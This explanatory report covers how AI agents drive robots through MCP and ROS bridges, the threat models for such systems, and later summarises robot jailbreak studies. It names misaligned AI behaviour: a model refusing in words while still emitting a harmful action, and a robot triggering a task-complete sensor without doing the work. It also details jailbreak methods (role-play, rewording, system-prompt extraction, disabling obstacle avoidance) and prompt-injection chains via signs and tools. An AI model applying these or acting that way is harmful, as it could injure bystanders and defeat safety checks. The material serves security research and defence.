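# AI agents that operate robots and machines through tool and protocol bridges: threat models and safety protocols

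## How does an AI agent's tool call become a physical movement?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. The function might search a database, send an email or start a motor, and agents now operate mobile robots, laboratory instruments and factory equipment this way. The model produces only text, so software called a bridge turns the agent's call into a command for the machine and turns the machine's data back into text or images. The command controls an actuator, which *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) defines as any device that produces physical motion. Heaters, pumps and valves also count as actuators here because they too have physical effects.

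Engineers used to write every bridge by hand, and many still do. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Berkeley, whose software drives 28 devices of 16 types through custom adapters. Connecting n agents to m instruments this way takes n × m hand-written links, whereas a shared protocol needs only n + m. For ten agents and thirty instruments, that is 300 links by hand and 40 with a shared protocol.

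The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation a year later. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification distinguishes the host (the application that runs the language model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (the program that offers the tools). A client sends a `tools/list` request to discover the tools and a `tools/call` request to run one. The server supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its parameters, which the model uses to choose a tool. In the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that must remember something between calls issues an explicit identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The project reports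 close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

### How the parts of a robot exchange messages

Inside the robot, a separate middleware layer called ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, carries messages between many small programs called nodes, each with one job. TU Delft's *ROS core concepts* describes a robot that follows a red ball. One node finds the ball in the camera image, another works out the steering direction, and a motor driver node converts that direction into instructions for the wheels.

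Nodes communicate in four ways.

- A topic is a named channel. Any number of nodes publish messages to it and any number subscribe, and the publisher gets no reply.
- A service is a request with a response, suited to quick operations.
- An action is a request for a task that takes time. The node that performs it reports progress along the way.
- A parameter is a setting of a node, such as a speed limit, that other programs can change while the node runs.

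One public robot server on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, comes with test prompts for three operations: publishing to a topic to move a small robot called TurtleBot3, calling a service to reset the simulated world, and calling an action to drive the robot forward one metre.

Wheeled robots usually take velocity commands on a topic called `/cmd_vel`. The chip designer Arm points out in a tutorial that any process that publishes to this topic can control the base, and that the standard navigation software is just another publisher with no privileged path.

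A program normally has to be a ROS node to communicate with other nodes. Rosbridge, which is older than language-model agents, removes that requirement. It is a node that accepts messages over a web connection, by default on port 9090, in JSON, a plain-text data format widely used on the web. Each message names an operation such as `publish`, `subscribe` or `call_service`, and rosbridge performs it for the sender. Its developers wanted web pages and other non-ROS programs to be able to use robots. An MCP server can connect to rosbridge the same way as any other web client.

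### From a sentence to the wheels

Suppose that a user types "move forward slowly". The host passes the sentence to the model together with the list of tools, and the model answers with a call. In the MCP format, without the fields that identify the client, it looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "publish_once",
   "arguments": {"topic": "/cmd_vel",
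                 "msg_type": "geometry_msgs/msg/Twist",
                 "msg": {"linear": {"x": 0.2}}}}}
```

`publish_once` is a tool in the ROS MCP Server, an open-source bridge. A Twist is the standard ROS message for velocity, in metres per second for straight motion and radians per second for turning. The user said "slowly" without giving a number, so the model chose 0.2. The message contains no distance or duration.

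The bridge then contacts rosbridge. In an earlier version of the server's code, which Glama hosts, one call produces three messages:

```json
{"op": "advertise", "topic": "/cmd_vel", "type": "geometry_msgs/msg/Twist"}
{"op": "publish", "topic": "/cmd_vel", "msg": {"linear": {"x": 0.2}}}
{"op": "unadvertise", "topic": "/cmd_vel"}
```

Rosbridge publishes the Twist on the ROS 2 topic. The base controller subscribes to that topic and calculates how fast each wheel must turn. For a base with two driven wheels, the ROS Wiki derives the wheel speeds from the forward speed v, the turning speed ω, the wheel radius r and the vehicle width b. The left wheel must turn at (v − ωb/2)/r and the right wheel at (v + ωb/2)/r. If v = 0.2 metres per second, ω = 0 and r = 0.05 metres, both wheels turn at 4 radians per second, or a little under two-thirds of a revolution per second. If the command also included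 a left turn of 0.5 radians per second and the base were 0.3 metres wide, the left wheel would turn at 2.5 radians per second and the right at 5.5.

What comes back to the model is a short text:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"success\": true}"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

A "success" result means only that the bridge sent its messages without an error, because rosbridge usually sends no reply to a publish message, according to a comment in the server's code. The result would be the same if a wheel were jammed or the topic name were misspelt.

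To find out whether the robot moved, the agent must make another call to read a sensor. The controller estimates the robot's position from the wheels and publishes the estimate on a topic called `odom`. The tool `subscribe_once` returns the next message as text, which might include a position of x = 0.1. Getting a camera image takes two calls. `subscribe_once` saves a frame as a file, then `analyze_previously_received_image` loads the file and returns it to the model as a JPEG. The second tool opens whatever file it finds, so an agent that skips the first call gets the previous image, and the result doesn't show how old it is.

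### When the stop call never arrives

A velocity command does not specify when the movement ends, so the agent must make a second call with `{"linear": {"x": 0.0}}` to stop the robot. That call may never arrive if the network drops, the host crashes, or the model treats the task as finished and ends its turn.

How long a robot keeps moving after a single velocity command depends on its base. Many robots use the controllers of ros2_control, a standard ROS 2 package. According to the ROS documentation, its two-wheel controller treats a command as stale after 0.5 seconds by default and stops the base. One command at 0.2 metres per second therefore moves the robot about 10 centimetres, plus its braking distance. Other bases have no such timer. In the Open Robotics forum thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, the developer of a ROS 2 safety node notes that many research platforms and proprietary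 bases offer only a plain `/cmd_vel` subscriber or a vendor's own driver. If such a driver holds the last command, the robot keeps driving until it hits something.

Even a stop that arrives may come late. In the hosted code, `publish_once` waits up to a second for a reply after it announces the topic, and up to another second after it publishes. The gap between "go" and "stop" can therefore include two seconds of waiting, plus the time the model takes to produce its next call. If the model takes three seconds, a base that holds its last command would travel the following distances.

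| Commanded speed | Base with a 0.5 s timeout | No timeout, stop after 5 s | No timeout, no stop for 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m | 1 m | 12 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m | 5 m | 60 m |

Because of the timeout, a single message moves the robot only a short distance. To cover one metre at 0.2 metres per second, a program must repeat the command for five seconds. Arm's example repeats it ten times a second, for a total of fifty messages. If that program runs separately from the agent and keeps publishing after the agent crashes, the timeout never triggers, because new commands keep arriving.

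Some bridges let a single call include both the start and stop commands. Glama's *ros2-mcp-server*, a small bridge, accepts commands such as "move forward at 0.2 m/s for 5 seconds and stop". The ROS MCP Server has `publish_for_durations`, which takes a list of messages, such as speed 1.0 then speed 0.0, and a list of delays. The stop then doesn't have to wait for another call from the model. In the hosted code, however, if the stop message fails, the tool still returns `"success": True` and reports the failure only in a list of errors further down.

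Sending the robot a destination is more robust than sending it a velocity. Moulard and colleagues recommend behaviours that tolerate a loss of communication, and contrast "go to x,y" with "set velocity to vx, vy". The navigation software on the robot can stop it at the destination, so it matters less if the agent stops sending commands. However, the robot will travel just as reliably to a destination that is wrong.

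### The public ROS servers

The developer group robotmcp maintains the ROS MCP Server, the most visible of these bridges. It requires adding a rosbridge node but no change to the robot's existing code. According to PyPI's *ROS MCP Server* page, a model can publish and subscribe to topics, call services and actions, set parameters and read sensors, on both ROS 1 and ROS 2. The page shows Google's Gemini using a mobile robot to fetch a Coke from a fridge, and Claude testing the gripper of a production industrial robot with only the technician manuals for reference.

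By default, the hosted version of the code runs on the user's own computer and looks for rosbridge there, so a fresh installation does not expose the robot to the internet. `publish_once` checks only that the topic, type and message are not empty before sending the message. It has no list of allowed topics and no maximum speed. Another tool, `connect_to_robot`, lets the model choose the network address of the robot it will control. The usage example for `publish_once` declares the type TwistStamped, a velocity message with a timestamp, but fills in the fields of a plain Twist, so a model that copies the example sends a message that does not match its declared type. As of version 3.1.2, from September 2026, the project still lists "permissions" among the new features it would welcome from contributors.

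It is hard to tell how many people use the project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its repository on the code-hosting site GitHub to April 2025. TypingMind's *ROS MCP Server* page lists about 1,500 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, but starring a project takes one click and is weak evidence of use. Socket's *ros-mcp* page, from August, lists 138 downloads a week. That figure leaves out anyone who copies the code straight from the repository, but it still suggests a community of experimenters more than a large fleet of working robots.

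*Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, a bridge announced on the Open Robotics forum, joins the robot's network as a ROS 2 node without rosbridge. Its listed features include a dry-run mode, a velocity cap and a set of blocked topics. MCP therefore allows a bridge to include limits, but whether a given robot has them depends on the installed package.

### Handing the task to another agent

The agent that talks to the user may not be the one that calls the robot's tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, is an open standard that lets agents find each other and hand over tasks. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, each agent publishes an Agent Card at a fixed web address that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and submits a task, which can be in one of eight states: submitted, working, input required, authorization required,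 completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A warehouse planning agent might use A2A to ask a fleet agent to take a crate to bay 4, and the fleet agent, which the original user has never dealt with, might then use MCP to move the robot.

### Why a motor differs from a database

Zhu and colleagues argue that an instrument is neither a stateless tool call nor another software agent, and the wheeled robot supports their argument. The effect of a command depends on the robot's state, so moving forward 10 centimetres is harmless in a corridor but ruinous at the top of a staircase. Repeating a web search after a lost reply does no damage, but a robot that receives "forward one metre" twice may move two metres. A command that was correct when sent can also be wrong by the time it arrives. Finally, only one program should control the robot at a time. If the agent and the navigation software both publish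 to `/cmd_vel`, the base receives a mixture of commands that matches neither program's output.

A machine's movement can use up a sample or crush a hand, and nobody can reverse that damage the way an administrator restores a deleted file from a backup. The injured person may be a bystander who never agreed to use the system and does not know that a language model is controlling the machine.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that an MCP tool schema or an A2A Agent Card can express none of these properties, which slightly overstates the problem, since a server's author can write a maximum speed into a parameter's schema or a warning into the description. But MCP has no common vocabulary that would let every client recognise a reservation or a physical limit. Protocols written for physical machines, including the Model Hardware Standard and the Robot Context Protocol, aim to address this gap.

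### Threat models, trust boundaries and safety protocols

A threat model specifies what to protect, who or what might threaten it, what abilities those threats have, and which parts of the system are assumed to be safe. Moulard and colleagues build theirs for ROS 2 from actors, assets and entry points. Their assets include physical safety and the integrity of actuator commands, and their actors range from the person beside the robot to a "cloud service" that sends it commands automatically. A language-model agent fits that last category best, but the fit is poor. The cloud service they had in mind in 2019 was something like a motion planner, which takes in coordinates, while an agent takes in ordinary language, much of it from people other than its user.

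A trust boundary is a point where data passes between a trusted component and an untrusted one. The request to move forward crosses several of these boundaries as it passes from the user's sentence into the model, from the model's output into the bridge, and from the bridge through rosbridge onto the robot's internal network. Sensor data crosses them in the other direction, and an attacker can exploit this path too. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows an object at a speed proportional to its distance. A malicious object tracker can make the robot accelerate suddenly by reporting that the object is very far away, without ever sending a motor command.

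An agent safety protocol is any set of message formats, rules or checks that limits what an agent can make a machine do. The definition is deliberately broad, covering elaborate schemes of signed permissions, a velocity cap inside a bridge, and the half-second timeout in the base controller, even though the timeout predates the agents it now limits.

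## Who or what can cause harm, and where does it enter?

Moulard and colleagues wrote the ROS 2 threat model in March 2019 and last revised it in January 2021. It is still a draft, and none of the robots it covers takes instructions from a language model. But most of the entry points it lists also exist on agent-controlled robots, so it provides a baseline, and later work has added the agent.

### The ROS 2 threat model

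Moulard and colleagues distinguish six kinds of actor: the person using the robot on the spot, a developer with administrator access, another robot, a remote operator, a cloud developer and a cloud service. For each one they ask whether the actor is next to the robot, because that determines whether the robot could harm them. Their assets fall under privacy (sensor data and stored files), integrity (the robot's behaviour and the safety of people around it) and availability (whether the robot responds in time). Attackers can reach these assets through six entry points:

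- the channels between the robot's own components
- administration tools, such as remote login
- the remote application interface, through which phone apps and cloud services send commands
- the system that deploys new code
- the sensors
- the physical ports of the onboard computer

The model also divides software into trusted and non-trusted components. A trusted component is one that the robot's owner or a vetted partner developed, built, tested and deployed. No component, trusted or not, should trust a non-trusted one. Files also need protection. The file that describes a robot's body usually contains its joint limits, and an attacker who deletes them can make the robot destroy itself.

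An agent's bridge fits the 2019 model as a remote application interface. The language model behind the bridge is neither clearly trusted nor clearly non-trusted. Trust in the 2019 model depends on who built a component, but a language model's behaviour also depends on the input it receives while running.

Moulard and colleagues use DREAD to score each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a maximum total of 15. They give 15 to an attacker altering messages between components and 11 to an attacker gaining unauthenticated access to the remote application interface, partly because they rate the second threat's exploitability at 1. That rating does not carry over to an agent, because someone can influence the agent's commands by putting a sentence on a web page it reads, without logging in to the interface. The scores are also rough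 judgements. *TRACE* (2026), which reviews threat-modelling methods and proposes a new one, notes that DREAD fell out of favour because it was too subjective.

The threat model then covers a TurtleBot 3 that a user steers with an Xbox controller. Without SROS, the security extension for ROS 2, any node can publish to any topic, so anyone who joins the robot's open Wi-Fi network can send it velocity commands. SROS requires an attacker to steal a node's credentials first, but an agent's bridge already has valid credentials. Someone who misleads the model can therefore make the bridge send a harmful command with a genuine signature, which authentication will accept.

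### What STRIDE covers

Moulard and colleagues sort their threats with STRIDE, a method that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. Its name consists of the initials of six categories:

- Spoofing is pretending to be another person or component. On an unsecured TurtleBot, any program can take the name of the joystick node and force the robot to stop.
- Tampering is changing data or software without permission, for example by altering a velocity command on its way to the wheels.
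- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove who took it. After a collision, the operator can blame the model and the model's provider can blame the camera if neither kept a reliable log.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not have it. A robot's video feed reveals the layout of a building and who is inside.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable, for example by jamming its Wi-Fi.
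- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that nobody granted. If a bridge runs every skill the model requests, the model can go beyond the task that the user authorized.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a procedure in which the analyst diagrams the system's parts and the data flows between them, then identifies which of the six categories apply to each part. The analyst next estimates each threat's impact and likelihood, plans countermeasures, and records the remaining risk. Working part by part can miss threats that arise only when two parts interact, so some analysts apply the categories to the interactions instead.

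STRIDE is a poor fit for accidents and for attacks on a model's reasoning. Moulard and colleagues list "A user accidentally misconfigures the robot" under none of the six categories, yet give it a risk score of 15, as high as their worst attacks. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a tool for tracking threats to MCP, points out that STRIDE was made for deterministic systems. Analysts usually classify prompt injection as tampering, although the malicious text may reach the model unaltered. The categories are still useful for sorting threats, and *MCPThreatHive* cites a taxonomy of 38 MCP threats that assigns all of them to STRIDE categories.

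### Six crossings between the user and the motors

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies STRIDE to a ground robot whose planner is a language model. The robot carries sensors, a computer and a motor controller. An edge server, a computer on the operator's side, collects the sensor data and sends prompts to the language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, which the edge server converts into commands and sends to the robot over a wireless link.

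Their data flow diagram shows the system as processes, data stores, and external entities, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The edge server contains five processes. A user interface accepts tasks. A vision encoder turns camera images and sensor readings into a description of the scene. A prompt builder combines the task and the scene with session memory and safety rules, and an interaction manager exchanges messages with the model. The orchestrator, which acts as the bridge, looks up the plan's steps in a skill library and sends the commands. The robot is the sixth process, and the three stores hold the session memory, the skill library, and the prompts and rules.

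One trust boundary surrounds the edge server and the other surrounds the robot. The user, the cloud model, an external camera overlooking the workspace, external services and the physical surroundings are outside both.

All six STRIDE categories apply to processes in the diagram, two to external entities, three to data flows and four to data stores. With 6 processes, 5 external entities, 26 flows and 3 stores, that makes 36 + 10 + 78 + 12 = 136 combinations of element and category for a single robot. *TRACE* lists this growth, or "threat explosion", among STRIDE's known weaknesses. Nagaraja and colleagues keep the analysis manageable by starting from six crossings, where data enters or leaves a trust boundary, which reduces the 26 flows to 14.

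| Crossing | What passes | Examples of threats |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Malicious instruction, stolen login, altered report that hides unsafe movement |
| Edge server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans and tool calls back | Substituted plan, leaked mission details, flood of requests that cuts off the model |
| External camera to edge server | Video | Replacement camera, phantom objects, text that the model treats as an instruction |
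| External services to edge server or cloud model | Maps, weather and other data | False data, instructions hidden in a result, data sent to an attacker's server |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Altered or replayed command, jamming, false report of success |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, sensor readings back | Misleading signs, false GPS signals, a device inserted in the camera connection |

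They consider the plans coming back from the cloud model the most consequential flow in the design because these plans become physical commands. A plan can be unsafe even without an attacker. Their example is a correctly formatted command for maximum speed in a confined workspace, which the edge server may forward unchecked. Jamming the wireless link can leave a robot repeating its last action indefinitely if it has no fail-safe. Accidentally losing a stop call has the same result.

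Nagaraja and colleagues describe six classes of adversary according to what each can do. A network-adjacent adversary can read, alter or inject traffic. A malicious or compromised external service can return crafted content, and a compromised perception source can supply manipulated images. A user may give harmful instructions deliberately or unknowingly. A hardware-tampering adversary can physically insert a device between a sensor and the onboard computer. The last class is the cloud model, which they treat as an "untrusted advisor" because its output may be wrong even when nobody has interfered with it. Adversaries can also combine these abilities.

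The threats include conventional cyberattacks, attacks on machine perception, and attacks on language models through their prompts, which are usually catalogued separately. On this robot, all three can enter at the same points. The wireless link, for example, can carry packets altered by an intruder, distorted sensor data that confuses the vision encoder, and text that the robot's camera picked up from its surroundings. Encrypting the link would stop the intruder from altering packets but would not block the text.

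Repudiation is a threat at every crossing because no component keeps signed, tamper-evident logs. After an accident, investigators could not tell whether the machine's movement came from the operator's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor or someone on the network.

### Three chains from entry to motion

Nagaraja and colleagues follow three attacks from their entry point to the robot's movement, because a list of crossings does not show how far an attack can travel.

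The first attack begins when a malicious operator, or someone using an operator's account, submits a request containing an adversarial instruction. The user interface checks the request's format and accepts it. The prompt builder adds the session history, the safety rules and the scene description, and the interaction manager sends everything to the cloud model. If the instruction overrides the safety rules, the model returns a plan that takes the robot into an obstacle or a restricted area. The orchestrator matches each step to a skill and sends the commands, and the robot carries them out.

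This attack succeeds only if the instruction gets into the system, the model produces an unsafe plan, and no later check catches it. In this design, nothing between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training, which the instruction is meant to defeat. Nagaraja and colleagues call the missing check a semantic firewall. The weakness applies to the design they drew, and real robots vary. Some public bridges cap the robot's velocity, which would block a plan to drive too fast but not a plan to drive slowly into a room where people are working with hazardous chemicals.

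The second chain starts when an attacker puts a sign with text in view of the external camera. The vision encoder includes the sign's words in the scene description, and the prompt builder passes that description to the model, which treats the words as an instruction and changes the plan. The weakness is the conversion of an image into language. A deceptive image typically made an older robot's vision system mistake one object for another, but here it can change the whole task because the model receives the scene and its instructions in the same form.

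In the third chain, the attack enters through a tool that the model calls inside its provider's systems. While working on a plan, the cloud model queries an external knowledge base controlled by an attacker, who uses the reply to claim that an updated site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in this zone. The model returns a plan based on this false policy. The edge server receives only the finished plan, so it can neither inspect the policy nor record that the model consulted it. The operator's own software could do both if it made the call. An MCP host, for example, receives a tool's result before passing it to the model and could log or filter it.

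All three attacks can outlast the original input. If the malicious text gets into the session memory, the prompt builder adds it to later prompts, even after someone has removed the sign or closed the attacker's account.

Nagaraja and colleagues did not test these chains on a robot, and they name physical validation as a next step. As evidence for the first chain, they cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two earlier projects that made language-model-controlled robots act harmfully. For the other two, they cite earlier attacks on the language models themselves, so the steps from the model's output to the robot's movement are inferred only from the diagram. They do not estimate how likely each chain is.

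The risks would differ on another machine. An attacker would find it harder to tamper with the hardware of a drone in flight, but the drone's longer radio range and reliance on GPS offer more ways to attack it. Running the model on the robot would remove the network link that carries prompts and plans, but would put all the processing on one small computer.

### What each threat model leaves out

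An attack through a part that a threat model assumes to be safe, or leaves out of scope, will not appear in its results.

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude attacks on the model's supply chain, such as poisoned training data, because the operator of their robot rents the model and controls neither its training nor its weights. They partly make up for this by distrusting all of the model's output, since a check that rejects a dangerous plan works whether the plan came from a planted backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Moulard and colleagues do include the software supply chain. An attacker who compromises a developer's workstation or the servers that compile ROS packages could put a vulnerability into code that the robot later installs.

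The two models also differ on privileged access. Nagaraja and colleagues assume that attackers cannot run privileged code at the start, whereas Moulard and colleagues consider an attacker who logs in as an administrator, and warn that many robot system images come with a default username and password. The assumption in Nagaraja and colleagues' newer model may therefore be too optimistic for a robot left on its factory settings.

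Nagaraja and colleagues exclude coordination between robots from their threat model. Moulard and colleagues list another robot as an actor but analyse their example platforms one at a time. So neither model covers a fleet in which one agent hands tasks to another through A2A and a compromised member can mislead the rest.

Work on MCP covers tools in much more detail than the robot models do, but it doesn't cover motors. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, identify 57 threats across the host and client, the model, the server, external data stores and the authorization server. They assume an attacker who runs or has compromised a server that the user connects to. They also assume that users tend to approve tool calls without reading them carefully, a weakness that both robot models omit. The threat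 model of the Lab Agent Protocol, by Zhu and colleagues, includes a related weakness, which is that a laboratory can correctly sign a device description that understates the danger.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's weights and the robot's full interface, from black-box attackers, who can only talk or type to the robot. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know which model does the planning but have no access to the motor controllers. White-box attacks are useful for finding the worst case but are the least practical, since they typically require an insider or a major leak. Black-box attacks are more practical but take a lot of trial and error. The survey covers only attacks on planning, not on perception or motor control.

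### Checking for missing classes

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the 2026 surveys, with 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to mid-August. It sorts attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker compromises, regardless of the technique or the final damage. For example, a printed sign and a specially patterned sticker may both send a robot to the wrong place. The camera reads the sign correctly, but the model wrongly lets the sign change the robot's task. The sticker corrupts the robot's perception. The two belong in separate classes because a more accurate camera would help against the sticker but not the sign. By the same rule, a backdoor counts as an attack on the model, even if a visible object triggers it years later.

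Liu and colleagues divide the system into twelve attack surfaces. Most correspond directly to the threat models above, but memory is listed separately, alongside retrieved documents and tool results. For an operator investigating an incident, it is more useful to ask who put the bad text into memory, so stored text can be assigned to the class that first introduced it.

Research on these surfaces is very uneven. Perception and the interfaces for actions and tools each appear in 29 of the 58 attack records. Middleware, networks and external services appear in only 6, communication between agents or robots in 4, and context and memory in 2. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure researchers' attention, not how often real attacks happen. There is less experimental evidence about intruders on a robot's network than about deceptive images.

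Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers and included risks that need no attacker. One is misalignment, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it because it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. A robot could fail in the same way, for instance by triggering the sensor that registers a finished task without doing the work. Gong and colleagues found few systematic studies of this problem in robots. Misalignment belongs under agent error, along with slips such as a wrong unit or a misread label.

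Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, treat random faults alongside attacks because the physical result may be identical. A robot can brake for a nonexistent obstacle because an attacker fired a laser at its sensor or because of a stray reflection. Worn parts, drifting calibration and intermittent power can also corrupt sensing or control. A class for false sensor data therefore has to include both faults and attacks. Otherwise, classifying an incident would require knowing whether someone caused it deliberately, which may be impossible to establish.

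Feng and colleagues also trace an attack that involves no language model. An unauthenticated program joins the robot's message network and publishes a false velocity command that pushes the actuator past its safe operating range. The command bypasses prompt filters and checks on the model's plans. Network intruders are therefore a separate class of threat, even when the robot's agent behaves perfectly.

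Delays and conflicts between components also need their own class because they can occur without an adversary, even when each component works as designed. A robot can lose its stop command, repeat a movement after a lost reply or receive conflicting velocities from two programs. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, treat a frozen or unavailable robot as the work of an adversary.

### The nine classes

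The table below combines these threat models and sorts each case by where the problem first enters. If a legitimate search tool returns a web page containing a hidden instruction, the cause is planted text, but if the tool's operator wrote the instruction, the cause is a hostile tool. A malicious package that poses as a bridge also counts as a hostile tool, while a rogue ROS node counts as a middleware intruder.

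The last three classes can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can also trigger them. For example, jamming can cause a connection fault, and a flood of routine requests can wear down the person who approves them.

| Class | Where it enters | Access needed | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading user | Typed or spoken task | Permission to instruct the agent, or a stolen account | Deliberate collision, entry into a restricted area, misuse of equipment |
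| Planted text or images | Signs, screens, documents and web pages that the agent reads | Ability to place or edit something the agent will see | Changed task or destination, or a stop in a dangerous place |
| Hostile tool, server or peer agent | Tool descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents | Control of a service or agent that the victim connects to | Unsafe plan based on false information, leaked data, spread to other robots |
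| Compromised model | Training data, add-ons or downloaded weights | Influence over the model's training or distribution | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears, then an action the attacker chose |
| Network or middleware intruder | Links between model, bridge and robot, including ROS topics and remote login | A connection to the network, often with stolen or default credentials | Forged, altered or replayed commands, or loss of control |
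| False sensor data or tampered hardware | Sensors, their cables and the robot's estimate of its own state | Closeness to the robot or physical access to it; none for a fault | Collision with an undetected obstacle, sudden braking, wrong position |
| Agent error or overreach | The model's own plan or tool call | None | Wrong object, speed or quantity, or an action beyond the assigned task |
| Timing, connection and coordination faults | Late, lost or repeated messages and competing commands | None | Movement that continues, repeats or no longer suits the situation |
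| Careless approver or mislabelled device | Approval requests and device descriptions | Authority to approve actions or describe the device | Hazardous action treated as routine, or limits set too high |

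## How can words and images redirect a robot?

Some attacks use only words, images or sounds and need no access to a robot's software. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone with no authority to instruct the robot leaves text or plays sounds where it will pick them up, and the model treats them as instructions. For both, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the outcome the attacker wanted. Depending on the experiment, that outcome may be a robot arm's movement or a line in a written plan.

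### RoboPAIR and BadRobot

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. It adapts PAIR, a tool for attacking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a request, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer from 1 to 10. The first model then uses the score to improve the request. PAIR works poorly on robots because it tends to produce text about a harmful act, or code that calls functions the robot does not have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and adds a fourth model, which scores whether the robot could run the code. The search stops when both scores reach 10 or after ten rounds.

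The experiments tested three systems, each with a different level of attacker access. The white-box target was NVIDIA's Dolphins, a driving model with public weights. It generated driving plans from short traffic videos, with no car involved. The gray-box target was a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The attackers knew its instructions and architecture but could not bypass its conventional mapping and control software. The black-box target was the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes voice commands and apparently used GPT-3.5. For each system, Robey and colleagues chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried to elicit each one five times per method.

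| Target | Direct request | Repeated without the harmful details | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5/35 | 35/35 | 33/35 | 9/35 | 35/35 |
| Jackal | 1/35 | 32/35 | 30/35 | 5/35 | 35/35 |
| Go2 | 3/35 | 34/35 | 31/35 | 17/35 | 35/35 |

To attack the Go2, the researchers first got the robot to recite its system prompt, the standing instructions that the manufacturer gives the model. They then ran the search on OpenAI's servers with that prompt and read the resulting requests aloud into Unitree's phone app. A trial counted as a success only if the robot physically did what they asked, but the movements were mild. "Delivering a bomb" meant walking forward one metre and sitting down. On the Jackal, one success in the bomb task was a written answer that named a spot next to a person. The perfect scores show that these models' refusals were easy to overcome,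 but they are much weaker evidence of how often someone would get hurt.

In the most worrying result, a request written as code turned off the Go2's obstacle avoidance and then told the robot to walk, so it would collide with whatever was in its path. The model could do this because the manufacturer had included a switch for obstacle avoidance in the robot's list of 24 functions.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can only talk to the robot and knows nothing about its model. They first tried 100 jailbreaks that people had used on chatbots. GPT-4-turbo complied with 25% of plain harmful requests but only 1% to 14% of the same requests inside a jailbreak, because the model took on the harmful persona and stopped acting as a robot.

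They then wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions and developed three methods, suited to robots, for getting a model to produce those actions. One is to put the request inside a role-play. Another is to demand a complete action in the format the robot's controller expects. The third is to reword the request so that it describes the movements without mentioning the harm. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model produced the harmful action.

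| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Insisting on an action | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39 | 88 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25 | 83 | 66 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Yi-vision | 49 | 79 | 65 | 74 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24 | 40 | 36 | 58 |

Newer OpenAI models resisted the attacks better than older ones. The three methods' average success rate was 81% on GPT-3.5-turbo, 71% on GPT-4-turbo and 49% on GPT-4o. Most of the improvement from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o was against role-play, the best-known of the three methods.

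Zhang and colleagues also connected GPT-4-turbo to two real robot arms, a UR3e and a smaller myCobot 280, and gave spoken commands. They tested each method with 35 requests. The arms carried out 68.57% of the harmful actions on average, compared with 22.85% for direct requests.

### Why a refusal in words is not enough

A robot's model usually answers in two parts, a reply for the user and a list of functions for the controller. Zhang and colleagues found that the two can conflict. When asked to attack someone with a knife, GPT-3.5-turbo declined in the reply but included the movement in the function list. The controller reads only the function list, so the refusal has no effect on the arm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict to training data, in which examples of refusal are mostly in ordinary language rather than code.

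Software can compare a model's reply with its action and block the action if it contradicts the reply. On LLaVA, such a check cut the success rate of the method that insists on an action from 36% to 21%. It cut the success rate of rewording by only two percentage points, because the model agrees to the reworded request and its action matches its reply. For example, a model may refuse to poison a person but agree to put a certain substance in that person's mouth.

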